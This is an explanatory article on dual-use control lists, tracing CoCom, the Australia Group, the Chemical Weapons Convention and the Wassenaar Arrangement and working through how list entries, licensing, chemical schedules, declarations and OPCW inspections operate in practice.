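# Dual-Use Control Lists: Controlling Dangerous Technologies Domain by Domain

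## What dual-use control lists are and how the three systems began

A dual-use control list is a published list of goods, materials, software and know-how that have both civilian and weapons uses. Anyone exporting a listed item must first get government permission, and some systems also require companies to declare what they make or use. Three systems maintain the main lists: the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention for chemical weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms.

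Thiodiglycol shows why governments want such lists. *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (Christian Science Monitor, 1988) reproduces a trade-magazine advertisement for the chemical, which is used in textile printing, photographic developer and ballpoint pen ink. It is also one step away from mustard gas. Governments chose to list it, which keeps it on sale but requires someone to check who is buying. A ban would have deprived textile printers and pen makers of an ordinary supply because of a handful of buyers, and no control at all would have let weapons programmes buy it openly. The *Guide to Schedules* (2018), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), places thiodiglycol in the middle of three tiers of chemicals and notes that even chemicals in the upper two tiers can have important scientific and economic uses.

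Thiodiglycol is a dual-use item, meaning a good, substance, piece of software or body of know-how with both civilian and weapons uses. It is also a precursor, a chemical used to make a toxic chemical. An export licence is a national authority's permission to send an item to a foreign buyer, and applicants usually get one. According to *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Australia Group members refuse a licence only when they have a particular concern about diversion, the movement of an item from its declared buyer or use to a forbidden one.

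An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree on common control lists and apply them through their national laws. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted four in June 2026: the Australia Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and separate groups for nuclear goods and for missiles. They distinguish export controls, which traditionally apply to every destination, from sanctions, which target one state or buyer to change its behaviour.

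### CoCom and the first common lists

Countries used shared lists to control exports before any of the three systems existed. On 1 January 1950 the United States and six European allies began to operate the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Communist states. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, CoCom had no treaty and perhaps no written agreement of any kind. It met in Paris, kept its lists secret and had no enforcement powers.

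CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear materials, and industrial goods. Nearly all the arguments were about the industrial list, which held dual-use items such as jet engines and computers. Members embargoed some industrial items outright, allowed others up to a fixed quantity, and allowed the rest if the seller monitored how the buyer used them. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception, which every member had to approve. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958, so its length depended on politics at least as much as on technology.

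Exceptions grew too, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States was known as the strictest member, yet by the 1970s it accounted for about half of the exceptions, because American firms led the world in computers and so had the most to sell. At first, American aid held the committee together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Aid began to fall substantially after 1955 while trade with the East grew, and by 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that whatever leverage the United States once had was gone. Europe and Japan still thought CoCom was useful.

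### Chemical weapons: the Australia Group and the Convention

The Australia Group grew out of the Iran–Iraq war. The UN Secretary-General had asked four specialists whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran, and if so, of what type and to what extent. Their report, the UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), concludes that aircraft had dropped bombs filled with mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Its conclusions don't mention suppliers, and the closest the report comes is a description of bomb fuses with Spanish markings. The usual account, which the Australia Group's *History* repeats, goes further and says the team found in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had bought at least some of the precursors through legitimate trade.

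In May 1984, SIPRI (1984) was still unsure whether the chemical weapons came from domestic or foreign sources, though export controls on some chemicals were already in place. NTI calls the evidence of foreign supply very clear, so governments must have learned of it from something other than the specialists' conclusions.

Each government had written its own rules, and buyers began to exploit the differences. A licence requirement in one country achieves little if the buyer can place the same order in another. In April 1985 Australia proposed that the countries with controls meet to align them, and 15 of those countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June.

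The Group's scope then widened, usually after a scandal. In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) writes that the exposure of Western suppliers behind Libya's Rabta plant led to markedly tighter controls on precursors, and dates the Group's expansion to cover biological weapons to 1991. The Group now has five lists, covering precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Members are not legally obliged to apply any of them.

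The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a treaty that bans the weapons themselves. No state party may develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and those that have them must destroy them. The treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, support that ban. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare the convention with four other security agreements and attribute much of its strength to inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out routine inspections, and any member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at a few hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. Members can punish a violation by suspending a state's rights or recommending collective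 measures such as sanctions, but for anything further they must turn to the UN Security Council.

### Wassenaar

The end of the Cold War left CoCom without its purpose. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, they agreed to keep using CoCom's lists at home until a successor was ready. Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, all former targets of CoCom, joined the talks to found the successor in September 1995. The first plenary, in Vienna in April 1996, adjourned without consensus. It resumed in July, when 33 founding states agreed on the basic document, and the new lists took effect that November.

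When Wassenaar replaced CoCom, members lost the power to block one another's sales. CoCom had required unanimity for each exception. Wassenaar's members still agree on the lists by consensus, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and reports some of them to the others. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* points out that national controls can therefore diverge.

| | Australia Group | Chemical Weapons Convention | Wassenaar Arrangement |
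|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None; members use national law | Binding treaty | None; members use national law |
| Membership | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China | 193 states | 42 states, including Russia but not China |
| Subject matter | Precursors, pathogens, toxins and related equipment, software and technology | Chemical weapons and three schedules of chemicals | Conventional arms and dual-use goods such as machine tools and computers |
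| Inspection powers | None | Routine and challenge inspections | None |

Many governments outside the two regimes copy their lists, and the EU bases its common dual-use law on them. China applied to join both regimes in the 2000s, but SIPRI reports that the applications stalled because members had doubts about its proliferation record, and China then lost interest.

### The idea of partitioned governance

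People who think about dangerous technology in general have begun to look at these systems as models for partitioned governance, which means strict control over a few named dangerous domains and ordinary freedom for everything else. In its current form, the idea reserves strict control for technologies where defenders cannot keep up with attackers, and leaves the rest open. The reasoning is that if a technology lets a small group do harm that nobody can affordably prevent, its spread makes everyone less safe, and states need common rules for it.

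The structure goes back at least to 1946, when *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American plan for the international control of atomic energy, proposed that an international agency should conduct "all intrinsically dangerous operations in the nuclear field". Nations and their citizens would be free to carry on the safe ones under licence and with little inspection. The report limited the agency's role because giving it a total monopoly would bring disadvantages so great that states might never accept international control at all. Even so, the negotiations at the United Nations ended in deadlock.

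More recent writing, much of it about AI, uses the test of attack against defence. A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, argues that where defence is impossible or hopelessly inefficient, the only realistic control is to limit a technology's spread in advance. It cites as a precedent the shared interest of the United States and the Soviet Union in keeping nuclear weapons from others. A second post, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" but says better technology might one day shift the balance towards defence. If he is right, no domain belongs under strict control permanently, and a list based on this test would have to remove items as well as add them.

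The principle and the precedents come mostly from different people. Wasil and colleagues cite the Convention and Wassenaar as precedents for AI agreements and draw lessons about verification, consensus and the pace of technical change, but they do not argue for a partition.

The founders of the regimes wanted something more modest. The Australia Group asks that its measures hinder weapons production, be cheap and practical to run, and leave normal trade alone. The clearest statement of Wassenaar's aims is Davis (1996), *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, a speech by the American Under Secretary of State for arms control. Davis spoke of preventing "future Iraqs", keeping arms from four pariah states (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea), and making sellers accountable to one another for their sales. Some partners would not accept even this. Only the United States wanted notice of transfers before they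 happened, and others objected to singling out unstable regions.

None of these founders sorted technologies by whether they favoured attack over defence. A machine tool went on the Wassenaar list because it helps to make good weapons, which is a much looser test. The history of the three systems is therefore fair evidence on whether governments can maintain controls once they have set them, but weak evidence on whether the balance of attack and defence is the right basis for deciding what to control.

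For a partition to hold, five conditions have to be met, and a failure in one can undo success in the other four.

1. Officials can describe the dangerous items. Thiodiglycol has a fixed chemical structure. A dangerous computer has no such natural boundary, and somebody has to choose one.
2. The description stays current. CoCom went through seven list reviews between 1954 and 1975, and by the American government's account most of the later changes only brought the technical wording up to date.
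3. Authorities can see transfers. A drum of chemicals passes through a port, but a design file or a piece of advice may leave no trace at any border.
4. The controllers agree, and they include the suppliers who matter. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom and could supply some of the goods it embargoed. Inside Wassenaar, Russia can veto a new entry and has done so.
5. Somebody catches breaches. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the outside world learned of its scale only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

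## How a list entry separates a controlled item from an ordinary one

Drafters of control lists can name an item, limit a named chemical's share of a mixture, set a technical threshold such as volume or precision, or specify the purpose an item was designed for. Entries for equipment often combine these methods. Whichever method the drafters choose, the entry will omit some goods that a weapons programme could use and include others that only ordinary firms want.

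### The five Australia Group lists

The nature of the goods largely settles how the drafters write each of the Australia Group's five lists.

| List | Examples | How entries usually draw the line |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons precursors | Thiodiglycol, sodium fluoride | Name and registry number |
| Chemical manufacturing equipment | Reaction vessels, pumps, valves, toxic gas monitors | Size and material, sometimes design purpose |
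| Biological equipment | Fermenters, cross-flow filters, spray dryers, safety cabinets | Technical features |
| Human and animal pathogens and toxins | Abrin, a poison found in certain seeds | Name |
| Plant pathogens | The fungi that cause potato wart and wheat stripe rust | Name |

The two equipment lists also cover related software and know-how. A Latin name does little to help an official inspecting a crate, so the US government produces an illustrated handbook. The Australia Group (2024) volume on biological items has photographs of infected wheat, seeds containing abrin and a centrifugal separator packed for shipment.

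### Names, numbers and mixtures

The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) names 91 precursors. Each row gives the chemical's name and its number in the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) registry, which chemists use worldwide. The first entry is thiodiglycol, 111-48-8. A third column shows whether the chemical is also on a schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and only 40 of the 91 are.

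The drafters made the structural formula the test for whether a chemical is controlled and kept the registry number as an aid to recognition. The number isn't enough by itself because some forms of a listed chemical, and some mixtures that contain it, have numbers of their own. If a buyer orders the hydrate of a listed chemical (the same compound with water bound into it), the exporter still needs a licence, whatever name or number is on the label.

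This kind of entry misses any molecule with a different structure, however similar its chemistry. Drafters can only fix this by adding related molecules one by one. Seventeen of the 91 entries belong to a single chemical family and differ only in the carbon groups attached to a common core. The scope of a list can also leave a gap. At its June 2026 plenary, the Australia Group (2026) renewed its call for strict export controls on chloropicrin, a choking agent allegedly used against Ukraine. Chloropicrin is on a Convention schedule but not among the 91 precursors, presumably because the list covers ingredients and chloropicrin is itself a toxic agent.

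Controlling items by name also covers a lot of innocent trade. Sodium fluoride, which is used in toothpaste, is on the list with no minimum quantity. Names work less well for pathogens than for chemicals because strains of one species can differ greatly in how harmful they are, whereas all samples of a pure compound are the same.

Many chemicals are shipped in mixtures, so their list entries need a concentration threshold. In 2001 the US Commerce Department adopted a new Australia Group policy that raised the threshold for mixtures of certain listed chemicals from 25 to 30 per cent by weight of any one of them, so a drum at 29 per cent was no longer controlled. A buyer can get around such a threshold by purchasing a mixture that falls below it and extracting the chemical. How much this matters depends on how hard the separation is, which a single percentage for many chemicals can't reflect.

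The same American rule dropped the licence requirement for certain medical, diagnostic and food-testing kits going to states that belong to the Convention. The controls had covered such kits by mistake, because the kits can contain small amounts of listed chemicals. The department kept licence requirements for anti-terrorism reasons and for embargoes.

### A reaction vessel

Equipment has no structural formula, so the drafters have to pick out measurable features that go with weapons use. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026), dated 12 March, begins with reaction vessels, the tanks in which manufacturers carry out chemical reactions. A vessel is on the list if it meets two conditions. Its total internal volume must be more than 100 litres and less than 20,000. And every surface that touches the chemicals must consist of one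 of these materials:

- nickel, or an alloy with more than 40 per cent nickel
- an alloy with more than 25 per cent nickel and 20 per cent chromium
- a fluoropolymer (a plastic of the Teflon type) with more than 35 per cent fluorine
- glass, including a glass lining or enamel
- tantalum or its alloys
- titanium or its alloys
- zirconium or its alloys
- niobium or its alloys

All eight resist corrosion, which is why a weapons maker would want them and also why drug and dye manufacturers do.

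A 500-litre steel reactor with a glass lining needs a licence because its volume is within the range and the chemicals touch only glass, a listed material. The gasket under the lid may be of an unlisted material, but under a note to the list, officials disregard gaskets, seals, screws and washers if they are interchangeable. A 100-litre model with the same lining needs no licence, because the entry begins above 100 litres. However, the volume that counts is the whole internal space, not the working capacity in a sales brochure, so a vessel sold as holding 90 litres could have an internal volume of 105 litres and need a licence. A 500-litre reactor in common stainless steel would not need one, because the usual grades contain too little nickel and chromium to qualify.

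The entry also covers agitators designed for these vessels, if they are made of the same materials, and the tantalum assemblies that engineers use to repair a damaged glass lining, so the owner of an old reactor may need a licence to repair it. Storage tanks have a separate entry with the same 100-litre minimum but no maximum, and the list doesn't explain the difference.

A size limit can't stop a buyer who makes do with smaller equipment. The Group partly addresses this in another note, under which members should also control the transfer of a whole plant "on any scale" if it was designed to produce a chemical weapon or a listed precursor. A 100-litre vessel that isn't controlled by itself is therefore controlled as part of such a plant. The Group has no comparable remedy for the opposite error, which is controlling equipment meant for legitimate use. The two conditions don't distinguish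 a drug company from a weapons programme, so whoever reads the licence application has to tell them apart.

### A lathe

The Wassenaar Arrangement controls machine tools according to their precision. Under its *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022), a lathe needs a licence if it can coordinate movement along at least two axes under numerical control and meets a precision threshold. Precision is measured by "unidirectional positioning repeatability", meaning how closely the machine returns to the same position when it approaches from the same direction each time, and a smaller figure means greater precision. The threshold is 0.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) for an axis with less than one metre of travel and 1.1 micrometres for a longer axis.

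A lathe with 60 centimetres of travel is therefore on the list if its repeatability is 0.8 micrometres, but not if it is 1.0 micrometres. A lathe with 1.2 metres of travel is on the list even at 1.0 micrometres, because the drafters allowed for the difficulty of achieving good repeatability over a longer distance. A lathe sold without its electronic controller is still covered, since the entry includes any machine that can be fitted with one according to the maker's specification.

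The manufacturer usually produces the figure. Instead of testing every machine, it may test five of a model and use the average for each axis to represent the whole model. Because licensing depends on this average, an unusually good machine can be exported without a licence, and an unusually poor one can need one. The drafters were more concerned about models just outside the control threshold. If a model's figure is no more than 0.7 micrometres above the threshold, which for a short axis means up to 1.6 micrometres, the manufacturer should confirm the figure every eighteen months.

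The entry exempts several kinds of machine used in ordinary trade. These include machines that can make only crankshafts, cutting tools, jewellery parts or dental prostheses. Lathes for contact lenses are also exempt, provided that the controller accepts only ophthalmic software for its part programs and the machine has no vacuum chuck, a device that holds the workpiece by suction. This exemption depends on what the lathe can do, so a seller's promise that the buyer makes contact lenses would not be enough.

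Some governments also control less precise machines. A British legal schedule, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, covers numerically controlled machine tools outside the standard entries if their positioning accuracy is 30 micrometres or better. That figure comes from an older and different test, so it can't be compared directly with Wassenaar's 0.9. Still, the gap is so large that the British drafters must have had much more ordinary machines in mind.

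A threshold also needs a property that is stable long enough for officials to agree on it. Machine tools have an international standard for measuring repeatability, but Brockmann points out that new technologies often lack such settled characteristics and are therefore hard to write controls for. Old thresholds can also remain in force after the reasons for them are gone. Exporters needed licences for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems until the Wassenaar Arrangement removed those entries, which its members now consider to have no military significance.

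Two countries can apply different editions of the list at the same time. Members agreed on the current list in December 2025, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page states that the list's effective date may vary between states.

### "Specially designed"

When no measurement separates a dangerous item from a harmless one, drafters rely on the designer's intent. Wassenaar lists robots "specially designed" to meet safety standards for places where munitions might explode, and exempts robots specially designed for paint-spraying booths. The Australia Group lists incinerators designed to destroy chemical weapons, if they also have specially designed waste-handling systems, run above a set temperature and use certain materials.

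A control on "specially designed" equipment misses general-purpose items such as a standard pump, which a weapons plant can use even though nobody designed it for one. An official must also find out what a designer intended, perhaps years earlier and in another country. The Australia Group's chemical equipment list defines twelve terms, including "production", "use" and "in the public domain", but not "specially designed".

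Entries based on design purpose can also cover protective equipment. The same list includes toxic gas monitors designed to detect "cholinesterase-inhibiting activity", which is how nerve agents harm the body. Many insecticides work the same way, so a monitor built to protect farm workers could need a licence.

Drafters also use "specially designed" to release goods from control. The chemical equipment controls do not apply to equipment specially designed for civil uses such as food processing, paper-making or water purification, if its design also makes it unsuitable for handling chemical weapons or listed precursors. A glass-lined vessel designed for a food company stays on the list if it would work equally well for handling precursors.

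### Controlled parts inside uncontrolled goods

A buyer who can't get a listed reactor might order an unlisted machine that contains one. Under an Australia Group rule meant to prevent this, an unlisted product needs the same scrutiny as a listed one if a controlled component is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove that component or use it for something else. Officials are to weigh the component's quantity, its value, the know-how it involves and any special circumstances.

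Suppose a firm sells a skid-mounted mixing unit consisting of a frame, some pipes and the 500-litre glass-lined reactor. The reactor accounts for most of the unit's value and can be removed with a spanner, so the unit needs a licence. A large bottling line with one small listed valve deep inside it probably doesn't, because nobody would buy the line to get the valve. Cases between these two are harder to settle. The Group gives no percentage of value at which a component becomes the principal one, so two governments could disagree in good faith about the same machine.

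### From the list to a licence

Suppose a dye manufacturer abroad orders the 500-litre reactor through a local distributor. The exporter must first classify the reactor by finding the list entry, if any, that covers it. In Britain this is the exporter's own responsibility. The official guidance, *The UK military list of items that require export authorisation* (2013), tells firms to check the latest version because the lists change about twice a year. The government's consolidated list combines entries from several regimes, and the UK Government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks those from Wassenaar's more sensitive categories.

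If the reactor is on the list, the exporter applies for a licence and has to show who will use it. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) direct officials to consider whether a distributor or broker can supply an authenticated end-user certificate, a signed document that names both the importer and the final user. For the reactor, the certificate must name the dye manufacturer as well as the distributor. Before approving the sale, the government should also confirm that the buyer doesn't intend to re-export the reactor, or that the buyer's own government would control a re-export under the same guidelines. If it can't confirm either, it should obtain an assurance that nobody will pass the reactor to a third country without its consent.

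Officials then assess the risk using a non-exhaustive list of eight factors in the guidelines. They consider whether any party has taken part in secret procurement, whether another government has refused this buyer before, whether the buyer has diverted earlier purchases and whether it can store the goods securely. They also consider the country, including its chemical activities and how well its export controls work. Officials also ask whether the purchase makes sense for the buyer. A furniture importer, unlike a dye manufacturer, has no obvious use for a corrosion-resistant reactor.

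The government must refuse if it judges that the buyer intends the reactor for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Otherwise it can approve the sale, with or without extra conditions. Approval also lets the exporter send the same user the minimum technical information needed to install, run and repair the reactor. A government may use a faster procedure for countries with "consistently excellent non proliferation credentials". Governments have written these tests into national law. BIS, the American export licensing agency, amended its licensing policy to match the guidelines that the Group adopted in June 2002.

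The list entry for the reactor only ensures that officials review the application. Their decision depends on what they know. A forged certificate can look genuine, and a first-time buyer has no record to check.

### When another government has already refused

A rejected buyer can try another supplier, so the Australia Group has a no-undercut rule. While one member's refusal of an export stands, another member may license an "essentially identical" export only after consulting the member that refused. The rule works only if members hear about one another's refusals. Countries that want to join must set up a system for reporting them, according to *Australia Group*, a chapter the Group's secretariat wrote for the World Trade Organization.

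This rule requires the second government only to consult, so it can still approve the sale afterwards. The definition of "essentially identical" also leaves gaps. For equipment, it means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee, the party that receives the goods. If the dye manufacturer is a front and its owners reorder under a new company name, the second application may not count as essentially identical unless somebody spots the connection. For chemicals, the definition refers to the same chemical, but it is unclear whether the consignee must also be the same. The rule also doesn't apply to refusals under catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items.

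Wassenaar requires less of its members. Under its founding document, the Initial Elements, they notify one another of refused exports of listed dual-use goods, twice a year in summary for most items and case by case for the more sensitive ones. One member's refusal doesn't oblige the others to refuse, or even to consult. If a member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused within the previous three years, it has to tell the others, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, by which time the goods may already have shipped.

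The reports let members see who is selling what to whom, and for some goods they also cover approved sales. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an archived American government page, describes the items on the Sensitive List as militarily critical and records a commitment to share as much information as possible on what American exporters ship to countries outside the arrangement. A government that undercuts another in Wassenaar may have to explain itself at the next meeting, but in the Australia Group it must discuss the sale before the goods leave.

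## The three chemical schedules and what each requires

Supervision under the Chemical Weapons Convention begins at the factory, earlier than export licensing, which begins when somebody wants to send goods abroad. Governments report every year what their chemical plants make, and OPCW inspectors visit some of those plants. How much of this a company faces depends on which of the three schedules its chemical is on. Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous chemicals with the fewest civilian uses, and has the tightest rules. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and its rules are fairly light.

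The schedules identify which chemicals inspectors should focus on. They don't define what is forbidden, as a note in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the part of the treaty that contains them, makes explicit. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose, so a state that attacked a village with an unlisted poison would breach the treaty just as if it had used sarin.

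Epibatidine, a frog toxin, is a recent example of a dangerous chemical that is on no schedule. In February 2026 five European governments announced their conclusion that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people is use of a chemical weapon, whether the poison came from an animal or a laboratory. It also says that epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX and has no commercial medical use, which would seem to qualify it for Schedule 1. Because it is not listed there, a laboratory can make small amounts for research without declaring them.

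### How a chemical gets its place

The Annex lists factors for negotiators to weigh but gives no formula for combining them. For Schedule 1, they consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, whether it otherwise poses a "high risk" to the treaty, and whether it has little or no peaceful use. A chemical may pose a high risk because of its toxicity, because its structure is close to that of a chemical already on the schedule, or because it is the precursor used in the last step of making one. Schedule 1 includes sarin, VX and two natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin.

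Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a "significant risk" and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists toxic chemicals, such as the incapacitating agent BZ, and part B lists precursors, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 chemicals need only pose "a risk", and they can include ones that industry makes in large quantities. Toxicity counts towards Schedule 1 if it "would" enable use as a weapon, towards Schedule 2 if it "could", and towards Schedule 3 if it "might".

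A chemical's schedule is a poor guide to how deadly it has been. Phosgene killed more soldiers than any other gas of the First World War, and its military record alone could justify putting it on Schedule 1. But the negotiators weighed danger against how much supervision an industry could tolerate, and they put phosgene on Schedule 3 because manufacturers of foams and hard plastics need it in enormous amounts.

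The three schedules have about fifty numbered entries, but some entries cover a family of molecules. Where an entry lists carbon groups in brackets, every combination of those groups is on the schedule unless the entry exempts it. A buyer therefore has less chance of finding a related chemical that isn't listed than with the Australia Group's list, which names chemicals one by one. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, describes a 2024 OPCW handbook with 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023.

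### Limits, thresholds and trade

Besides the three schedules, the treaty has a fourth class for plants that make unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", a term that covers nearly all carbon compounds with a definite name and structure. The main rules for the four classes are as follows.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unscheduled organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Sarin, VX, ricin | BZ, thiodiglycol | Phosgene, chloropicrin | Many dyes, drugs and pesticides |
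| Limit on quantity | 1 tonne per country | None | None | None |
| A site must declare above | 100 g a year for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | 1 kg of BZ; 100 kg of other part A chemicals; 1 tonne of part B chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
| Inspectors may visit above | Every declared facility | 10 kg, 1 tonne and 10 tonnes respectively | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
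| Trade with states outside the treaty | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with an end-use certificate | No special rule |

Schedule 1 is the only schedule for which the treaty limits how much a country may have. A state party may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time, all of it for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Production normally takes place at a single small-scale facility approved by the government, in vessels of at most 100 litres, which is also the size above which the Australia Group's control on reaction vessels begins. A state may approve one other facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, such as testing gas masks, and further facilities with the same limit for research and medicine. It must give notice of a new facility of this kind at least 180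 days before operations start, according to OPCW guidance (2020).

Schedule 2 declaration rules apply to sites that use the chemicals as well as those that make them. Part VII of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires a declaration from any site that produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold amount in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next year. A textile printer that uses two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must therefore make a declaration. Under Schedule 3, sites have to declare only production. The UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), puts the threshold at 30 tonnes of a chemical in a year. A cosmetics firm that buys a thousand tonnes of triethanolamine, a common ingredient on Schedule 3, does not have to make a plant declaration.

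NACWC's *Thresholds* notes that the inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold. The gap keeps inspectors away from small sites while still giving the OPCW some idea of where the chemicals are. The ratio is smaller for Schedule 3, where the thresholds are 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection.

The trade bans now affect very few buyers. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, lists four states outside the treaty: Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed but not ratified. The ban on Schedule 2 trade gave outsiders a commercial reason to join, but with 193 states now in the treaty, few are left to persuade. Joining also lifts the ban whatever the new member's record, as it did for Syria in 2013. For Schedule 3 exports to states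 outside the treaty, the importing government must certify the use, the user and the quantity, and promise that nobody will re-export the chemical. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) wrote that seven states parties had declared Schedule 3 exports to three of the four outsiders.

States that belong to the treaty may trade Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals freely with each other, and the OPCW compares what the exporting and importing states declare about each trade. This comparison works well for Schedule 1 chemicals, for which both governments must also give notice before a shipment. States declared 29 Schedule 1 transfers for 2023, and both sides reported 28 of them. The comparison works badly for Schedules 2 and 3, where the two states' declarations did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to need declaring.

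Some of these mismatches come from differing definitions. According to a WTO chapter on the Convention, states lacked a common understanding of "import" and "export" until 2008, when they agreed that, for declarations, "import" means physical movement into a state's territory from another's. Fifteen years later, the importing and exporting states' declarations still didn't match for seven in ten of the larger transfers. A diverted shipment would produce the same kind of mismatch, and an analyst would have to find it among hundreds of clerical ones.

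### Plants that make nothing on the schedules

The fourth class covers sites that produce unscheduled organic chemicals, because of what they could make instead. These sites are subject to inspection because their equipment is versatile, according to a UK government guide for companies awaiting inspectors (2016). A pesticide plant that handles phosphorus compounds has staff and equipment that a nerve agent programme could use, so the treaty sets a lower declaration threshold for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

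The class leaves out plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, which removes most oil refineries. It still covers 4,441 of the 5,072 sites that inspectors may visit.

### One company, three products

Suppose a British company makes three scheduled chemicals in 2026. A small unit makes 2 kilograms of chlormethine, a cancer drug that is on Schedule 1 because it is a nitrogen mustard. A second plant makes 25 tonnes of thiodiglycol for ink, and a third makes 150 tonnes of triethanolamine for cosmetics.

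The drug unit makes well over 100 grams but less than 10 kilograms, so it may operate if the government approves it. The thiodiglycol plant is above the thresholds for both declaration and inspection. The triethanolamine plant must declare, but at 150 tonnes it is below the threshold for routine inspection. If it made 150 tonnes of an unscheduled dye instead, it would have to declare the dye only if the molecule contained phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

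The company reports to the British authorities, who compile the national declaration. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, plans for Schedule 1 chemicals must reach the OPCW at least 90 days before the year begins, and plans for Schedules 2 and 3 at least 60 days before. For 2026, the deadlines were 2 October and 1 November 2025. A declaration of what the company actually made in 2026 is due by 31 March 2027.

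If the thiodiglycol plant is new, its first inspection should come within a year of its initial declaration, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. The treaty requires at least 48 hours' notice. Inspectors compare the plant's activities with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The drug unit is also subject to inspection, more often than the plant.

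The rules also depend on the destination. The company may not sell thiodiglycol to Egypt, and may sell triethanolamine there only with a certificate from the Egyptian government. It may sell either chemical to Brazil, a state party, without permission under the treaty, but it will still need a British export licence because both are on the Australia Group's list.

### How many sites inspectors reach

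The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut this to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, but the number had recovered to 200 by 2024.

| | Sites liable to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
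| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 11 |

At this rate, inspectors would visit a Schedule 2 site about every five or six years and a Schedule 3 site about every 37. Sites in the upper two schedules are inspected more often than those below, but before rounding, a Schedule 3 site was slightly less likely to be visited than a plant that made no scheduled chemicals. This is partly because the OPCW picks sites in both of these lower classes at random, and counts a site that makes several kinds of chemical as already inspected if inspectors have been there under another heading. The treaty also limits any one country to 20 inspections a year across these two classes, however large its industry.

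The 2025 total was again 200 inspections, in 39 countries, with seven more at Schedule 2 sites and seven fewer at unscheduled plants. In November 2025 the OPCW (2025) adopted a budget with 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the old level. The Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might make the 2026 plan impossible to achieve. The 2027 plan could also change, as a draft budget for that year went before the Executive Council in October 2026, according to the catalogue in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

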